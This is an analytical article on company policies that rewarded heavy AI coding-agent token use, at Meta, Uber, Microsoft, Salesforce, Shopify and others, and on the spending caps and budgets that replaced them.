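Amazon's leaders are right to ask managers to compare heavy token use with delivery, since neither is a reliable sign of the other. But almost every heavy-use team would fail that comparison if "matching" gains had to be proportional to token use. At the JetBrains rate, a team that used ten times as many tokens as usual would make only about 35% more commits.

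A fairer test is whether the extra work is worth more than it costs. Suppose an engineer costs the company $20,000 a month and uses $856 of tokens, as at the company with the doubling target. The tokens are worth their cost if they raise the engineer's useful output by a little over 4% and do not create more work for colleagues.

An improvement that small would be almost impossible to see in one team's figures. At JetBrains, an engineer's weekly commits were typically about double or half their own average. If each week's variation is independent, the average for a team of eight over a 13-week quarter has a standard error of about 7%. A comparison of two quarters has a margin of error of roughly 19% either way, so a manager could spot a doubling of output but not a gain of 5% or 10%.

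Dividing tokens by commits would not be a reliable way to find wasteful engineers either, because many engineers have a high ratio only some of the time. Of the 34 JetBrains engineers with the highest ratios in odd-numbered weeks, only 17 were also in the top tenth in even-numbered weeks.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend recording which task each agent session was for. A manager could then find out what became of an expensive task and ask whether anyone needed it.

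## How have other companies handled the same problem?

Meta, Uber, Microsoft, Salesforce and Shopify also used rankings, dashboards or minimum usage levels to encourage their staff to use AI. By late 2026, most had closed or renamed a ranking, limited spending, or started asking what they were getting from the tokens.

| Company | What it encouraged | What happened | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
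| Meta | High token use, through an employee-built ranking | Engineers described idle agents and throwaway work | Closed the ranking and reportedly limited spending |
| Uber | High AI use, through rankings of engineers | It spent its 2026 AI budget in about four months | Capped spending and made agents cheaper to run |
| Microsoft | Token use, through a dashboard | An engineer admitted padding to avoid looking idle | Moved one division from Claude Code to its own tool |
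| Salesforce | Spending at least $170 a month | Engineers generated projects they would never use | Removed upper limits for some teams |
| Shopify | AI use, through reviews and a ranking | Staff sent one another unchecked AI output | Renamed the ranking and questioned the top users |

### Meta's "Claudeonomics"

A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude, from the company's usage data. It covered more than 85,000 employees and listed the top 250, who competed for titles such as "Token Legend". Gergely, in *‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend*, relays these details from The Information and adds what engineers at Meta told him. The engineers said that many colleagues were running agents that achieved little, and that people near the top of the ranking were producing throwaway work, as anyone could see by reading their prompts. One engineer also blamed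 some outages on careless use of AI to write code.

Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is about 700 million each, equivalent to 300 of the 40-step agent runs in the earlier example, although a few heavy users probably accounted for much of the total. Gergely estimates that these tokens would cost $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, and perhaps $100 million or more with a discount. The $900 million figure works out to $15 per million tokens, which is the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output. Most of an agent's tokens are cheaper input, so the earlier estimate of $27 million to $180 million is probably closer.

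Meta took the leaderboard down within a day of The Information's report. In June, *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta was also curbing employees' spending on AI tools, including Anthropic's.

One long-serving engineer suspected that Meta had wanted the extra usage all along, because records of engineers working with agents could help train its next coding model. Nobody at Meta has confirmed this, and records of pointless tasks would make poor training material. A simpler explanation is that employees stood to gain from using more AI. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Meta took AI use into account in performance reviews, whereas Amazon told its employees that the leaderboards would not count.

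### Padding to avoid the bottom of the table

At Microsoft and Salesforce, Gergely found engineers who inflated their token counts because they were afraid of looking like light users. Microsoft had run a dashboard of its heaviest token users since January. Some of its most senior engineers were in the top five, and vice presidents who spent most of the day in meetings were in the top 20.

A newer Microsoft engineer was worried about job security and did not want to appear to use "too little AI". The engineer asked an agent questions that the documentation could have answered much faster, had it prototype features nobody planned to build, and gave it tasks that would have been quicker to do by hand. A manager would find this harder to spot than an idle agent, because each task resembles ordinary work. It wastes the engineer's time as well as tokens.

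Salesforce gave its engineers a program that compared their spending with an expected minimum, then $100 a month for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor. Engineers could also look up what any colleague had spent, and many aimed for slightly more than average, which pushes the average up. If everyone spent 5% more than the previous month's average, spending would rise by 80% in a year, even if no one tried to spend the most.

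### Why Microsoft cancelled Claude Code

Microsoft's Experiences and Devices division, whose products include Windows, Outlook and Teams, planned to stop using Claude Code by the end of June 2026. Windows Central, citing The Verge, reports that the division's developers were to switch to GitHub Copilot CLI, Microsoft's own coding agent. Microsoft's official reason was that it wanted them to use one tool. Sources told The Verge that cost was also a major factor, since the company's financial year ended on 30 June.

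Both reasons could be true, and neither implies that agents had failed. The developers were switching from one agent to another, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues had linked the two tools' arrival at Microsoft to more merged pull requests. Copilot CLI still lacked some of Claude Code's features and was less popular with staff, according to The Decoder, so the switch may have reduced productivity somewhat.

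Amazon did the opposite at about the same time, opening Claude Code to engineers it had been steering towards Kiro. Both companies sell a coding agent, so each has to choose between letting engineers use the tool they prefer and having them improve its own product.

### Uber's overspent budget

Uber encouraged its engineers to use AI as much as possible and ranked them by how much they used. In April 2026 its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already", though the money was meant to last all year.

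An overrun shows that the forecast was wrong, but not that anyone wasted money. If three times as many engineers as expected adopt a useful tool, a year's budget runs out in four months even if they use it sensibly. Willison (2026), in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, notes that Uber would have set its budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. The Information reported in May that Anthropic had also moved to charging customers by the token, which caught out many other companies.

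Uber could not show that its AI budget was well spent either. In May, its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to connect the usage statistics with more useful features for customers. "That link is not there yet," he said (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*).

Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Someone who uses two tools can therefore spend $3,000 a month, although some reports describe the cap as a limit on an employee's total spending. Willison calculates that this would come to as much as $36,000 a year, or about 11% of the median pay package of an Uber software engineer in the United States. He considers the cap a rational response and much more sensible than a leaderboard.

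The company also looked for savings in how its agents worked. Medisetty (2026), in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, breaks the bill into six parts:

spending = people using agents × sessions each × exchanges in a session × calls to the model in an exchange × tokens in a call × cost of a token.

Because Uber multiplies the parts together, cutting three of them by 20% each would almost halve the bill (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

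Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) describes several of the changes:

- A router, which is software that chooses a model for each task, sends smaller jobs to cheaper models.
- Interactive sessions stop at 400,000 tokens, even when the model could handle a million, which limits the record that an agent has to resend.
- Stored text lasts an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often leave a session idle for longer than that.
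- Engineers can see what a session has cost so far while they are working.

Uber also built a dashboard that flags more than a dozen kinds of wasted spending. The dashboard is more useful than a token total because it shows engineers specific problems to fix.

Weekly requests to Uber's agents grew 9.4-fold after February, while total spending had been stable since April. Because these figures start from different months, the cost per request did not necessarily fall ninefold. With the same model, the cost of 1,000 requests fell by nearly 34% from its April peak, so the same budget would pay for about 50% more requests. The rest of the growth must have come before April or consisted largely of requests to cheaper models.

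Naga wrote in August that Uber had treated efficiency "as an engineering problem rather than a budget problem" instead of restricting access to control costs. This account omits the cap, which may have discouraged some of the most expensive use. Medisetty reports that agents now account for more than 70% of pull requests, but that figure does not show what customers gained, which Macdonald had asked.

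### The $500 million Claude bill

The largest reported overrun is also the least certain. In Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026), an unnamed consultant says a client spent half a billion dollars in one month because it set no usage limits on employees' Claude licences. Axios does not name the client or mention a bill or a second source. When Osmonbekov repeated the story in October, she attributed it to Axios but left out the consultant, which made it sound better established.

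The amount is possible but surprisingly large. Landymore cites research by Ramp, which tracks business spending, that found the heaviest corporate users of AI spent about $7,500 per employee each month. At that rate, the client would need about 67,000 employees to spend that much. Roytburg reported in May that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of more than $70 billion a year, or about $5.8 billion a month. This one client would therefore have supplied nearly 9% of their combined revenue that month.

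A very large company could have done this, but the consultant might also have been describing a commitment for several months or repeating an exaggerated number. The story is a reasonable argument for setting limits, which are easy to impose, but poor evidence of how much companies usually waste.

### Shopify and the "slop grenades"

Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the online-shop software company Shopify, told staff in April 2025 that "reflexive AI usage" was now a baseline expectation. *Shopify staff must use AI, Lütke says* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that AI use would count in performance reviews and that teams wanting more people would first have to show that AI could not do the work. Lütke also promised that the company would share its losses with AI as well as its wins (Fortune, 2025). This resembles Amazon's later advice to treat an unhelpful tool as "a finding, not a failing", although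 engineers whose reviews include AI use may be reluctant to report many losses.

Shopify also had a token leaderboard in 2025 and celebrated the people at the top. Farhan Thawar, its head of engineering, told Gergely that the company had since renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. If someone's spending jumps within a day, Shopify can cut off their access, which they can restore if the jump was deliberate. These cutoffs have caught runaway agents and exposed faults in Shopify's own systems.

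Thawar also talks to the biggest spenders about their work. He has learned more by asking who had the highest cost per token than who spent the most in total, because people with expensive tokens were often doing interesting, in-depth work. Gergely thinks these conversations discouraged padding, since an engineer would have found it awkward to explain an idle agent. That seems likely, but the evidence is one executive's account of his own policy.

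Controls on spending do little about poor work, which can be cheap to generate. In September 2026 Lütke complained that employees were tossing "slop grenades" at each other, meaning code and emails generated with AI and barely read. Colleagues then have to review the result and discover that it is wrong, he said, according to Osmonbekov (2026), *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone*. If an engineer spends five minutes and 50 cents generating a change, and a colleague spends an hour finding out that it does not work, the engineer's token bill includes only the 50 cents.

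Osmonbekov also cites a survey of 962 American desk workers by BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab. About 53% admitted sending colleagues "workslop", polished AI output that needs fixing, and 38% had received it. Recipients estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month revising it. Workers were more likely to send it where employers encouraged AI use, but that may be because people there use AI more, so the survey does not show that encouragement makes each piece of work worse.

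Lütke still supports using AI. According to Wallstreetcn's account of the same interview, he said that about half of Shopify's pull requests now start automatically from conversations in the company's chat. Shopify's agent, River, works only in public channels so that junior staff can watch how experienced colleagues use it. This could help with the loss of learning that worries some junior developers elsewhere.

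### The case for large token budgets

Scott Wu, chief executive of Cognition, called tokenmaxxing "directionally correct" but said that some companies had got carried away. *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he would rank engineers by "how much output they're actually producing". Under that ranking, Ben, the engineer in the earlier example, would gain nothing from his idle agent. But if "output" meant pull requests, he could raise his rank by splitting his changes or by throwing slop grenades.

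Wu argues that tokens are clearly worth buying if engineers can ship three times as much. The arithmetic is correct. If an engineer costs $20,000 a month and AI triples the value of their work, the company could spend up to $40,000 a month on tokens without losing money. But a threefold gain is hard to achieve. In the studies outside Amazon, ten times the spending was associated with only about 30–50% more output.

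Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, argues against rationing because a company can recover from overspending in the next quarter, but not from being left behind. Uber's experience supports the claim about overspending, since it steadied its spending within months. The claim about being left behind is less certain, because a company that waits can buy better models for less money, though its engineers will still need time to learn how to use them. Even if Cohen is right about both, his argument supports generous budgets but not rewarding people for using them up, since the company learns nothing from an agent that runs overnight without a useful task.

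Meta's Andrew Bosworth and Nvidia's Jensen Huang also favour spending heavily on tokens for engineers. Landymore reports that another Nvidia executive already spends more on AI for his research team than on its pay. Nvidia sells the chips that process tokens, Cognition sells the coding agent Devin, and Meta develops AI models. Their executives may know better than most what heavy use can achieve, but they also benefit when other companies copy them. Macdonald, whose company was mainly a buyer of these tools, was more doubtful.

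### Caps and budgets since October

AT&T and Walmart were limiting employees' AI use in June, according to Constantin. Restrictions spread in the autumn, including to companies that still wanted more AI in their work. In October, Apple lowered the daily limit for some engineers from $300 to $200 and was considering $100 for some teams, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026). Even a $100 limit would allow about $2,100 over a month of 21 working days, more than Uber allows for one tool.

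*AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) describes a leaked memo from Accenture, a consulting firm, under which the company pays centrally for $29 of Claude use per person each month. Anything more has to come from a project's budget, with approval. Some employees had been spending as much as $1,000 a month. Accenture denied that it had set a firm limit and said the $29 figure illustrated one part of how it funds AI. Waterschoot accepts that a basic allowance plus project money is a sensible design.

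These arrangements fail in different ways. A daily cap stops a runaway agent quickly, but it can also interrupt a large job worth finishing. A monthly cap leaves room for such a job, though an agent left running could use up the whole allowance in a weekend. Project budgets make someone connect the cost with a result, which is closest to what Amazon's leaders say they want. But these budgets put experiments at risk, because no client has asked for that work. Any allowance can also become a target if employees think managers will cut whatever goes unspent.

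Companies are also trying to be more selective about which people and tasks get expensive tokens. The Information's *Cognition’s Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers* reports that large companies are using smaller models and sending only the hardest requests to the most expensive models. Cognition plans to go further with a new measure that would reserve heavy use for its most efficient engineers. A measure that simply divided output by tokens would give the largest budget to someone who hardly uses AI.

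### Where Amazon's memo fits

Like Uber's and Shopify's executives, Amazon's leaders still want engineers to use AI but no longer want them to compete over how much they use. Their advice to examine the teams with the highest adoption resembles Thawar's conversations with top spenders, although spending is a better measure than adoption for finding idle agents.

Uber, Apple and Accenture controlled costs by changing what employees could spend or who had to approve it. Amazon's memo differs most in this respect, because its leaders set no dollar limit for engineers in it and instead appeal to frugality and good judgement. A running cost display like Uber's, which shows when an agent has become expensive, would help an Amazon engineer who wants to be frugal.

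Amazon may be less worried about its AI bill because it runs models on its own servers and earns money when other companies use AI. But Meta also has its own data centres and still reportedly limited spending on outside tools, so owning servers does not remove the problem.

The leaders also pay more attention to people who use AI too little. A spending cap has no effect on an engineer who never opens the tool, whereas the percentile rule would prompt a manager to ask why. But the Microsoft engineer who asked an agent for answers already in the documentation was trying to avoid that kind of attention. If Amazon's managers ask about low use more often than high use, they could encourage the same behaviour even without a leaderboard.
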